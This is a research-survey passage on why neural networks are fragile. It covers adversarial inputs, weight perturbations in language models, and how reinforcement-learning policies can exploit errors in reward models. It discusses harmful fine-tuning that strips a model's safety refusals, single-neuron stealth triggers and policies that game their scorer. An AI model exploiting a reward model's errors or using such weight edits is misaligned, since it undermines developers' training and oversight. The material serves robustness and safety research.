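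They also measured distances from the noisy copies themselves, where the theorem applies without the assumption of flatness. For all five networks, these distances were already close to the maximum that the error rate allows. A network can therefore become much more robust around noisy images only by making far fewer mistakes on them. Even with σ = 0.6, an ℓ2 distance above 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

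This resembles the result on concentric spheres, where the error rate also accounted for the distance to the nearest error. Neither result explains why the errors occur. Part of the cause seems to be ordinary failure to generalise. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

If errors on noisy images and adversarial errors have a common source, defences against one should help with the other. Training on noise moderately improved robustness to attack, and adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images. Several published defences that only hid the gradient from attackers gave no improvement on noisy images, so Ford and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on such images as a test for false robustness that takes little computation. The benefits don't extend to every kind of corruption.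 On images with severely reduced contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with about 85% for the ordinary one.

MNIST is an exception to the link between robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial inputs. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, an adversarially trained MNIST network had 78.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push a black pixel past a threshold of 0.5, whereas noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels past it. Rounding bends the decision boundary sharply, so the approximation that treats it as flat no longer applies.

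### The region a network assigns to one class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ask how many dimensions are filled by all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. This differs from counting pixels or measuring the spread of photographs. They call this set of images the network's perceptual manifold for the class. In most of their tests, "confidently" means with a probability above 0.9.

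To sample the set for "cat", they start from an image of uniformly random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. They repeat this from many starting points and measure the dimension of the results in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It estimates how many directions one can move in while staying inside the set, but it is too low when the true dimension is high.

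For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the nearest-neighbour method gave a dimension of at least 500. Real photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10 and a nearest-neighbour dimension of about 20. The paper's main comparison, 3,060 with 20, mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large on either one.

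They hypothesize that this gap causes adversarial inputs. If the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it.

#### The toy model

A simple model makes the hypothesis more precise. Suppose the region is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point of the cube to the ellipsoid is then approximately

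(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a mean square of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance, because movement within the ellipsoid can't reduce it. In the remaining d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a length of R.

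In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension. Two random points are 512 apart on the same scale. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and is rough at the high end, where it gives about 11 for the radii in the simulation.)

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is far longer than the changes that fool real networks. The error that Ford and colleagues found near their CIFAR-10 image was more than 40 times closer. The toy model therefore gets the direction of the effect right, but something other than dimension must account for most of the closeness. A class's region can also have a high dimension without having a large volume. Regions with a probability above 0.9 can't overlap, so the ten classes each fill at most a tenth of the cube on average.

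#### Eighteen networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to just over 70%, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension. The most robust networks had participation ratios of around 250, still far above the 10 of real photographs. The search also had to travel farther from random noise as the dimension fell. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern, and an ordinary one had regions with a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a maximum of 150,528.

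Robust networks also produced a few samples that people could recognise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the "deer" region had a participation ratio of 80, and a search starting from pure noise produced an image that looked like a deer. Nearly all samples from high-dimensional regions still looked like noise.

These are correlations across existing networks. Nobody had trained any of them to have low-dimensional regions, and most of the robust ones became robust through some version of adversarial training, which also flattens the decision boundaries and moves them away from images. Either change could produce the robustness, with the lower dimension as a side effect. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly and measure whether robustness increases.

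The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. The starting images of uniform noise vary almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small change is enough to make the network confident, the final samples are still nearly noise and keep nearly all of its dimensions. If larger changes are needed, the samples can become more alike. A participation ratio of 3,060 may therefore mean little more than that every noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat, which is almost the same fact the hypothesis is meant to explain. Starting the search from photographs gave similar but slightly shorter distances, so the closeness isn't peculiar to noise, but this result doesn't show whether high dimension causes the closeness or the reverse.

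The results on CLIP need more caution. Salvatore and colleagues defined a caption's region as the images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to that caption, but real photographs typically score around 0.3 with a short caption. The region for "a photo of a cat" therefore leaves out ordinary photographs of cats. That region had a very high dimension, but so did the region for a string of random letters.

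### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are fragile mainly because they have learned real patterns in the data that are easy to disturb, rather than because of geometry. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each x. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robustly useful features over other useful ones.

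One experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trains a network on images whose labels all look wrong to a person. The researchers take a picture of, say, a dog, alter it slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, and add it to a new training set with the label "cat". A new network trained on this set still achieves good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the small changes must contain something that also distinguishes real cats.

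In one version, they chose the new label at random. In another, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so all dogs became "cats", for instance. The second version is the harder test because a network that relies on visible content would mislabel ordinary test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks still learned the fragile features.

A companion experiment removed fragile features instead. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded the same way to both. The new image contained mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without attacks. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the resulting classifier was accurate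 but had almost no robustness.

These results are hard to explain with geometry alone. If an attack only pushed each image into the nearest error, and the location of that error was unrelated to the classes, a second network could not learn about real cats from the altered images. The results also offer a natural explanation of why attacks transfer, since different networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features.

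But the experiments show only that some attacks exploit such features. Ilyas and colleagues say so, and cite adversarial inputs that Nakkiran constructed without using any predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. The constant pixels that Bai and colleagues inserted seem to be a clear example. Those pixels are identical in every training image, so they can't predict the class, yet changes to them accounted for most of the attacks' effect.

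Both kinds of cause may contribute to the effect of resolution. Larger photographs contain more fine texture, which may include more patterns that are predictive but easy to disturb. That would fit the especially large effect for AI-generated images, where the classifier has to identify the generator from clues that are probably faint. But enlarging digits adds no new patterns, and ordinarily trained networks still became more fragile on the enlarged digits.

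### Features that share directions

The newest of the main rival explanations attributes fragility to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs this interference is small because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features a little and choose the signs so that the interference adds up on one target.

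Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks pack in more features when each feature is rarer in the data. The damage from attacks rose with the number of features packed in, except for a dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features.

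They couldn't control superposition in a real image classifier, so their evidence for real classifiers is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into separate features, on versions of ResNet-18 with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions better, which suggests that features overlap less in those versions. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while a single-step attack barely raised the number.

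Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the prediction more exact. They used an artificial task in which they could recompute the true class after any change, and forced the network's information through a narrow layer. The changes found by gradient attacks matched those calculated from the overlap between features, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own perpendicular direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs.

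Stevinson and colleagues then inserted narrow layers into image classifiers. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlap between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on the other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation dropped to 0.16. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, raised it to 0.79 without any narrow layer, apparently because the network then used only a few of its dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary. The correlation of 0.16 suggests that overlap between classes at the final layer accounts for little of an attack's structure when the layer has enough dimensions for every class.

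In the superposition account, more hidden dimensions make a network less vulnerable because they let it keep its features apart, whereas in the linear calculation, more input dimensions give an attacker more small changes to combine. The superposition account therefore predicts that larger images are easier to attack only if the number of features grows faster than the space available to represent them.

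Superposition and fragile features may also be part of the same explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. In its experiments, adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features than ordinary models, and the dropped features had interfered with other features more than the retained ones did.

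## Whether the same geometry holds for network weights

The explanations so far hold a network's weights fixed and change its input. The output depends on both, and a large network has far more weights than input values, so a small change to the weights might do great harm for the same geometric reasons. Training makes many small changes to the weights, so it might also run into harmful ones by itself.

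### The linear calculation for weights

Let f be the score that a network gives one fixed input, and let θ be the network's p weights. A small change δ to the weights shifts the score by about ∇θf·δ, where ∇θf is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. This has the same form as w·η for the linear classifier, so the same reasoning applies. If the gradient has length G, a change of ℓ2 length r can move the score by at most about rG. A random change of that length has a cosine of about 1/√p with the gradient, so it typically moves the score by about rG/√p.

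For a network with 8 billion weights, the worst direction is therefore about 90,000 times as effective as a typical random one. The ratio for the input values of a 224 by 224 colour image is 388.

The same calculation shows how much random noise a network should tolerate. Adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.003 to each of 7 billion weights changes the weights by a vector of length 251. In a linear approximation, that change moves the score about as far as a step of length 0.003 along the gradient.

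Unless the gradient is tiny, harmful weight settings must lie very close to the trained ones, but the calculation doesn't imply that training moves toward them. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes an input attack as the same gradient descent that trains a model, except that it changes the input and raises the loss. Training lowers the loss, so each step moves away from the weights that are worst for the training objective. The step may still raise another loss, depending on the angle between the two losses' gradients. If training takes a step −ηg, another loss with gradient g′ changes by about −ηg·g′, which is close to zero when the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

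### Random and gradient-chosen corruption

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared random and gradient-chosen changes to the weights of trained networks. The main test moved every weight up or down by the same amount ε, with the signs either random or chosen to raise the loss, as in the fast gradient sign method. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-34, a convolutional image classifier.

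| ε | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, gradient | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | unchanged | 62.2% | unchanged | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | unchanged | 22.2% | unchanged | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |

An attacker needs to change only a few weights if they are well chosen. When 100 weights were chosen using the gradient, changing each by 1 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Changing 100 random weights by the same amount had no measurable effect.

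The gap between random and gradient-chosen weight changes is large but much smaller than √p. ResNet-34 has about 22 million weights, so the linear calculation gives a ratio of up to about 4,700. On ImageNet, random noise had to be somewhat more than ten times as large as the gradient-chosen change to do comparable damage.

Curvature explains part of the difference. To a linear approximation, a random change is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so its average effect is zero. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, calculate what remains. For a random change of ℓ2 length ε, the loss rises on average by

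tr(H)ε²/(2p)

where tr(H)/p is the average curvature of the loss over all p directions. The worst-case rise is about εG for small ε. Making both changes ten times as long multiplies the worst-case effect by ten but the average random effect by a hundred, so random noise catches up as the changes grow.

Training can reduce this fragility. Sun and colleagues trained networks to keep their loss low under gradient-chosen weight changes, much as adversarial training does for inputs. This raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 71% to 88% under a weight change of ℓ2 length 0.2. It also raised accuracy with unchanged weights from 94.3% to 96.1%, whereas adversarial training on inputs usually lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs.

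### Language models under random noise

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests as they moved the weights in a random direction.

The scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain level of noise and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, and the knowledge and mathematics scores didn't change up to 0.0015. The coding score fell to 0.80 from 0.88 at 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. They found no clear basin in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the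 7-billion-parameter model's.

Part of the flatness comes from the scoring. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so noise can change a model's confidence without changing its score. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities of the answers instead, the landscape was smooth. They argue that the basins are more than a scoring effect, because noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B refused a request for hacking advice in different words each time, even though text generation was deterministic.

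To check that a few random directions represent most of them, the researchers used the Clopper–Pearson method, which turns the number of successes in a sample into limits on the true proportion. With 100,000 samples, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. The exact noise level is uncertain, because the paper gives 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another for a closely related result. This kind of test can't find rare harmful directions. Among 100,000 random directions in 7 billion dimensions, even the one closest to the worst direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.00005 with it.

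Chen and colleagues therefore used gradients to search for the worst direction. On all three models, every score collapsed at the smallest step they tried, so the results give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest harmful step.

It is unclear whether longer training makes models more tolerant of noise. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found that its basin widened throughout training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for models with 15 to 90 million parameters, where the same amount of noise did more damage after longer pre-training. The two results may describe different stages of training, since the GPT-2 run ended at about 160 tokens per parameter, while a 30-million-parameter model in the other study went from about 130 to more than 4,000.

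### Fine-tuning compared with noise

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) changes the weights in directions that are neither random nor chosen to do harm. Chen and colleagues compared three cases on Qwen2.5-7B, moving the weights along each direction by the same distances as in the random changes.

The first was the direction from the model to its official long-context version, which they treat as benign fine-tuning. The safety score was about as stable in this direction as in a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of training on harmful answers gave a direction in which the safety score collapsed quickly while the other scores held up.

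Harmful fine-tuning mainly removed the model's refusals, while the worst directions they found destroyed every ability. Their description of this fine-tuning as moving in nearly the worst direction therefore seems too strong, since a direction can be very bad for one skill and almost neutral for the others.

They also propose that random noise sets an upper limit on the harm from benign fine-tuning, since such fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their GPT-2 results contradict this if one compares weight changes of equal length. Random noise of length about 394 raised the model's loss on its original kind of text from 3.05 to 7.41. Fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, changed the weights by a length of only 3.9 but raised the loss to 8.53, making it roughly a hundred times as damaging per unit of length.

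A weaker version of the proposal has more support. Tolerance of noise may help a model keep its abilities during fine-tuning, even though noise doesn't limit how much fine-tuning can harm it. When Chen and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 with random noise added to its weights at every step, the same two changes raised its loss from 3.11 to only 3.52 and 6.69, respectively.

### Matching a weight change with an input change

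Chen and colleagues also argue that fragile weights imply fragile inputs. A language model's first layer uses a matrix W to convert each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding of a token x is Wx. Changing the matrix by δ_W gives Wx + δ_W x, while changing the input by δx gives Wx + Wδx. They assume that W can produce any embedding from some mixture of tokens. Then for any δ_W, some δx gives the same result, so a harmful change to this layer's weights has a matching harmful input.

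*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) compares changes to a network's weights with changes to its inputs. It uses the comparison to explain why sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network against harmful weight changes, also improves robustness to adversarial inputs.

For a linear score w·x, the same geometry holds exactly for weights and inputs. A weight change δw can move the score by up to ‖δw‖‖x‖, and an input change δx can move it by up to ‖w‖‖δx‖. Changing either vector by 1% of its length therefore has the same maximum effect on the score.

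The match is looser for a language model. The required δx will usually be a fractional mixture of many tokens, which nobody can type into a prompt. The match also covers only changes to the first layer, whereas the search for the worst direction covered all the weights. And changing a token's embedding affects every prompt containing that token, while the matching δx applies to one prompt.

The argument is stronger in the other direction, from robustness to weight changes to robustness to input changes. If a token appears only once in a prompt, replacing it with another token has the same effect on the first layer as overwriting its embedding with the other token's. A model that withstands every weight change of that size will therefore also withstand the replacement. But Chen and colleagues find that only a small fraction of replacements correspond to small enough weight changes, such as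 adding or removing a word's leading space. They call the analysis heuristic and exclude attacks that change how the text divides into tokens.

### Whether a concentration theorem applies

The result that Ford and colleagues used for noisy images also applies to noisy weights. If noise with standard deviation σ makes a network fail some test with probability μ below one half, at least half of the noisy networks are within σ·Φ⁻¹(1−μ) of one that fails. For σ = 0.003 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.007, while the noise in a network with 7 billion weights has length 251.

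This is a concentration result for weights but, as with images, it describes only the noisy copies. The trained network at their centre could be much farther from failure.

Chen and colleagues use the same geometry to derive a guarantee. If a model's average score under noise is s, then after its weights move by a distance d, the average score under noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d/σ)

With s = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score stays above one half only for d below 0.0038. The shortest fine-tuning run they measured, on harmful data, moved the weights by 0.071, where the guaranteed score is practically zero. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. Because the guarantee has to cover the worst direction, the region's radius is tens of thousands of times smaller than the length of the noise, a factor that is again of order √p.

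The theorems about every classifier assume a distribution of inputs, not just noise around one point, so a version for weights would need a distribution of trained networks. The initial weights have a known, concentrated distribution, usually with independent coordinates. But training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, and none of these theorems shows that the resulting distribution is concentrated. A theorem about trained networks would also have to assume that bad networks make up a large enough share of them.

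Even then, concentration would apply equally to good and bad settings of the weights. If one noisy copy in 1,000 is better than the original by some margin, at least half of the copies lie within 3.09σ of a better one. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that such improvements are fairly common. They added noise of 0.005 per weight to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the share of noisy copies that did better on a given task rose with model size. Copies that improved on one task tended to get worse at others. Random changes to the weights can therefore affect performance on a particular task, even if large models tolerate noise well overall.

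Gan and Isola also selected the best 50 of 5,000 noisy copies and combined their answers by vote, which mostly matched or beat standard training methods. They conclude that specialists for many tasks surround the original weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) obtained similar gains without changing the weights. It gave each copy a fixed random bias toward some output tokens, then again selected copies and combined their answers by vote. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the same number of copies with noisy weights reached 74.7%. The gains from selection and voting are therefore poor evidence about the geometry of weight space.

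### How training differs from an attack

An attack on an image only has to raise the loss on that image, but a weight change affects every input. If 1,000 examples have gradients of equal length that are perpendicular to one another, the gradient of their average loss is only about 3% as long as each one. Training also tends to shrink the average gradient, even if the gradients for single examples stay large. Breaking a network on one input may therefore take a much smaller weight change than breaking it on most inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) also distinguishes the worst weight change for each example from the worst one shared by a whole batch.

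Distance also matters less for weights than for inputs. An attacker can change an image only slightly if it is to look the same, but training has no such limit on how far it moves the weights. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 3.1 for one training run on Alpaca and 359 between a Qwen mathematics model and a reasoning model built from it. The second distance is greater than the length of the noise at σ = 0.003, yet the reasoning model worked. Training may therefore miss a harmful setting close to the starting weights and reach a distant one.

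Distances between weight settings have no fixed meaning, because settings that are far apart can compute the same function. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but can change the gradients with respect to the weights.

High dimension on its own makes accidental harm less likely. If only d of the p directions in weight space affect some skill, a random step puts about d/p of its squared length into them. For a million directions out of 8 billion, that is one part in 8,000. For training to harm the skill, something other than high dimension would have to push its updates toward those directions.

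### How curvature could steer training

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose such a reason. They start from the puzzle that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's safety training. For example, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass over the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, random steps would be very unlikely to have this effect.

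They explain that the gradient changes direction during training. Suppose a is progress on the new task, b is movement in a direction that harms safety, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − c·ab for some constant c. When a and b are both zero at the start, the gradient has no component along b, so the first step looks safe. But once a has grown to t, training also pushes b at a rate of about ct, and b grows to about ct²/2.

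Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Early in training, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is the training time. The damage to the skill grows as the square of that movement, and so at least in proportion to t⁴. At the t⁴ rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The theorem has three main conditions. The skill must depend strongly on a few directions, the first gradient must be nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path toward them. The resulting damage is inevitable, as Springer and colleagues call it, only when these conditions hold. The result depends mostly on the third condition, and they say the curvature it requires still takes too much compute to calculate.

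Their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B support the first condition. When they trained all the weights, most of the datasets that damaged safety, such as bad medical advice, also produced total weight changes that overlapped more with the safety-sensitive directions than the changes from harmless datasets did. The pattern was unclear for LoRA, which restricts weight changes to a small set of directions. The overlap measure uses only the finished weight change, so it can't show whether curvature bent the path or the gradient pointed into those directions from the start.

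*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also reports that harmless data can damage safety even when none of the examples have gradients that conflict with it. But it finds that safety training makes the model less sensitive to weight changes in the directions that matter for safety, and that later fine-tuning concentrates the sensitivity in parts of the last layers. Fine-tuning may therefore create some of the sharp curvature, which would complicate Springer and colleagues' account.

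Another possible reason is that useful changes in behaviour need very little movement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split the effect of LoRA into a part shared by all inputs and a part that varies between them. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the shared part alone kept 85% of the improvement. If a change that is the same for every input can bring out an ability the model already has, a similar change might suppress its refusals, though their experiments didn't test this.

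### Fragile solutions that training doesn't seek

None of these mechanisms is necessary if fragile networks are common among those with a low average loss. The quadratic network from the concentric-spheres experiments shows how this can happen. It makes no errors only if all 500 of its αᵢ values lie between 0.59 and 1. If we picked each value at random between 0.4 and 1.2, the chance that all 500 would fall in that range would be about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. Yet almost every network picked this way would misclassify fewer than one random point in a trillion, because the values average about 0.8.

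This count doesn't determine which weights training reaches, because training doesn't pick them at random. But the count does show that a low average loss rules out little, since almost all the networks that pass a random test would have errors an attacker could find. Training also receives almost no signal to avoid them. When Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network at a perfect solution, training on a fixed dataset moved it to a fragile one.

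Someone with access to a network can also create a rare error deliberately. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) show that an attacker can change the weights and bias of a single neuron so that the network gives any chosen output on one trigger input. With high probability, the change does not affect the network's performance on a validation set the attacker has never seen. Ordinary training does not push the weights toward such a change, but an average over test inputs would not reveal it either. When the training score itself contains errors that a policy can exploit, however, raising the score can lead training toward those errors.

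## Whether the same geometry holds for a policy's outputs

Developers often train a language model, called the policy, by having a second network score its answers to prompts and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is a trained network much like an image classifier, except that its inputs are the policy's outputs. If nearly every answer lies close to one that the scorer overrates, the policy may not have to change much to produce bad answers that score highly.

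### The scorer's error set

The usual scorer is a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard form, in which a gap of s between two scores corresponds to a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 2 gives 88%.

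The error set consists of the answers that the scorer rates highly but people would not. This is the definition used in image classification, with human judgement as the true labelling. Treating human judgement as correct is a simplification, because an answer can fool people too.

A scorer that rarely errs on ordinary answers can still be a bad target for training. Davis (2024) points out in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that even a function that is almost always right on natural inputs can be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

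### Which premises carry over

The theorems about images assume many dimensions, freedom to change each one, a distribution that spreads through the space and a limit on the size of the change. Text clearly meets the first two conditions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and the policy may choose any token at any position. But a token can't change slightly, so the natural distance between two answers is the number of tokens that differ, which corresponds to the ℓ0 measure for images.

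Real text occupies a tiny part of this space. The copy of GPT-2 that Chen and colleagues trained had a loss of 3.05 on its own kind of text, which makes it about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely tokens. Text that unpredictable fills roughly 10^1,325 of the 10^4,699 possible sequences, or a share of 10^−3,374. Text is therefore localized much as photographs are, and a theorem that requires a bounded density would guarantee nothing about it.

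The distance budget doesn't carry over either. An attacker has to leave a photograph looking the same, but nobody requires an answer to resemble some earlier answer. Developers usually penalise the policy for drifting from the model it started as. Training then maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β·KL

where R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's probabilities and the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

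This penalty depends on how rare an answer was under the starting model, not on how many tokens differ from another answer. Suppose the overrated answers had total probability q under that model. A policy that gives only those answers, in their original proportions, has a divergence of ln(1/q). If q is one in a million, the divergence is 13.8, or 0.014 per token for a 1,000-token answer. Switching to this policy raises the training objective if the overrated answers score more than 13.8β above the average.

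A fixed divergence allowance per token lets a policy reach rarer errors in longer answers, much as a fixed change per pixel gives an attacker more total distance in larger images. If developers tolerate a divergence of 0.1 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total allowance of 100, which is enough to reach a set of answers whose total probability was originally 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Whether the larger allowance helps the policy depends on how fast errors become rarer as answers get longer.

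### A bound for 1,000 tokens

If tokens were independent, the earlier result for independent coordinates would apply. Suppose each answer has n = 1,000 independent tokens and the error set has probability 1%. Let D be the fewest token changes that turn a given answer into an error, and let m be the mean of D. Changing one token changes D by at most 1, so by a standard inequality for independent variables, the chance that D falls below m by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/n). The same bound holds for the chance that D exceeds m by t or more.

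An error has D = 0, which is m below the mean. Since 1% of answers are errors, exp(−2m²/n) is at least 0.01, and m is at most √(500·ln 100), or about 48. D can exceed its mean by 48 or more in at most 1% of answers, so 99% of answers are within about 96 token changes of an error, less than a tenth of the answer's length. If the error rate is one in a million, that distance rises to 131. With a 1% error rate and answers of 10,000 tokens, the distance is 303, or 3% of the answer's length.

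The guarantee no longer holds when tokens depend on each other. Suppose a model answers in Welsh 1% of the time and in English otherwise, and the scorer errs only on Welsh. The error set has probability 1%, but turning an English answer into a Welsh one means changing nearly every token. The inequality works because the effects of many independent choices average out, but here the single choice of language affects all 1,000 tokens.

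Milder dependence weakens the bound gradually. If an answer consisted of 100 independent blocks of ten tokens, the same calculation would put 99% of answers within 31 blocks, or about 310 tokens, of an error. With 20 blocks of 50 tokens, the distance would be 14 blocks, or 700 tokens. Real text does not divide neatly into independent blocks, and nobody has a comparable bound for it.

The independence assumption does hold in one place, the random draws used to sample an answer. A language model picks each token using a fresh random number, so a 1,000-token answer is a function of 1,000 independent draws, and the theorem applies to them. If 1% of answers are errors, then for 99% of samples, someone could make the model produce an error by replacing at most 96 of the draws. But changing one draw early in an answer can alter every token after it, so the resulting error may have little in common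 with the original answer. The theorem about image generators required the generator to be smooth for the same reason.

A 1% error rate would be a problem for training regardless of the geometry. A policy that samples 100 answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one error, and if an erroneous answer scores well, training makes it more likely. The distance from the policy's usual answers to an error matters only when errors are too rare to sample. In that case, it also matters whether the score rises along the way.

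### Editing one answer and training on many

An attacker who edits one answer can tailor every token to that answer and, with access to the scorer's weights, can follow the gradient of the score with respect to the answer. Standard reinforcement learning samples answers and adjusts the policy's weights to favour those that scored well, without using that gradient. The weights are shared across all prompts rather than tailored to one answer, so a trick that works on one prompt in a thousand adds far less to the average update than one that works on every prompt.

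Training can still exploit many small effects at once. Suppose the score is the sum of 1,000 effects, each worth +a or −a depending on one choice of style, and the policy starts by making each choice at random. In a single answer, the other 999 choices add noise of about 32a, so one score gives almost no information about any particular choice. Averaging over 10,000 answers cuts the noise to about 0.3a, and the same answers can be used to estimate all 1,000 effects. Once the policy has learned to make every choice in the way that raises the score, the score is 1,000a above its starting average, about 32 times its original standard deviation. Trial and error therefore gives the same √n advantage as the linear calculation.

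The example works only because each choice raises the score separately and has the same effect on every prompt. An error that needs 20 particular tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, appears once in 10²⁰ answers. If a partial match doesn't raise the score, training will never find the error. So a policy in training should be good at finding broad, additive weaknesses in a scorer and bad at finding isolated ones. How far a small update to the policy's own weights can change its behaviour is a separate question.

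### Opponents that confuse a policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a related case in *Adversarial Policies*. A frozen robot policy, the victim, plays a simulated two-player game against a second policy that trains to beat it. The adversary can't tamper with the victim's sensors and can only move its own body, which the victim observes. The victim's network therefore plays the same role as the scorer in language-model training, with the adversary's posture as its input.

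The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against older versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million and could see the victim's actions but not its weights. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the adversarial blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

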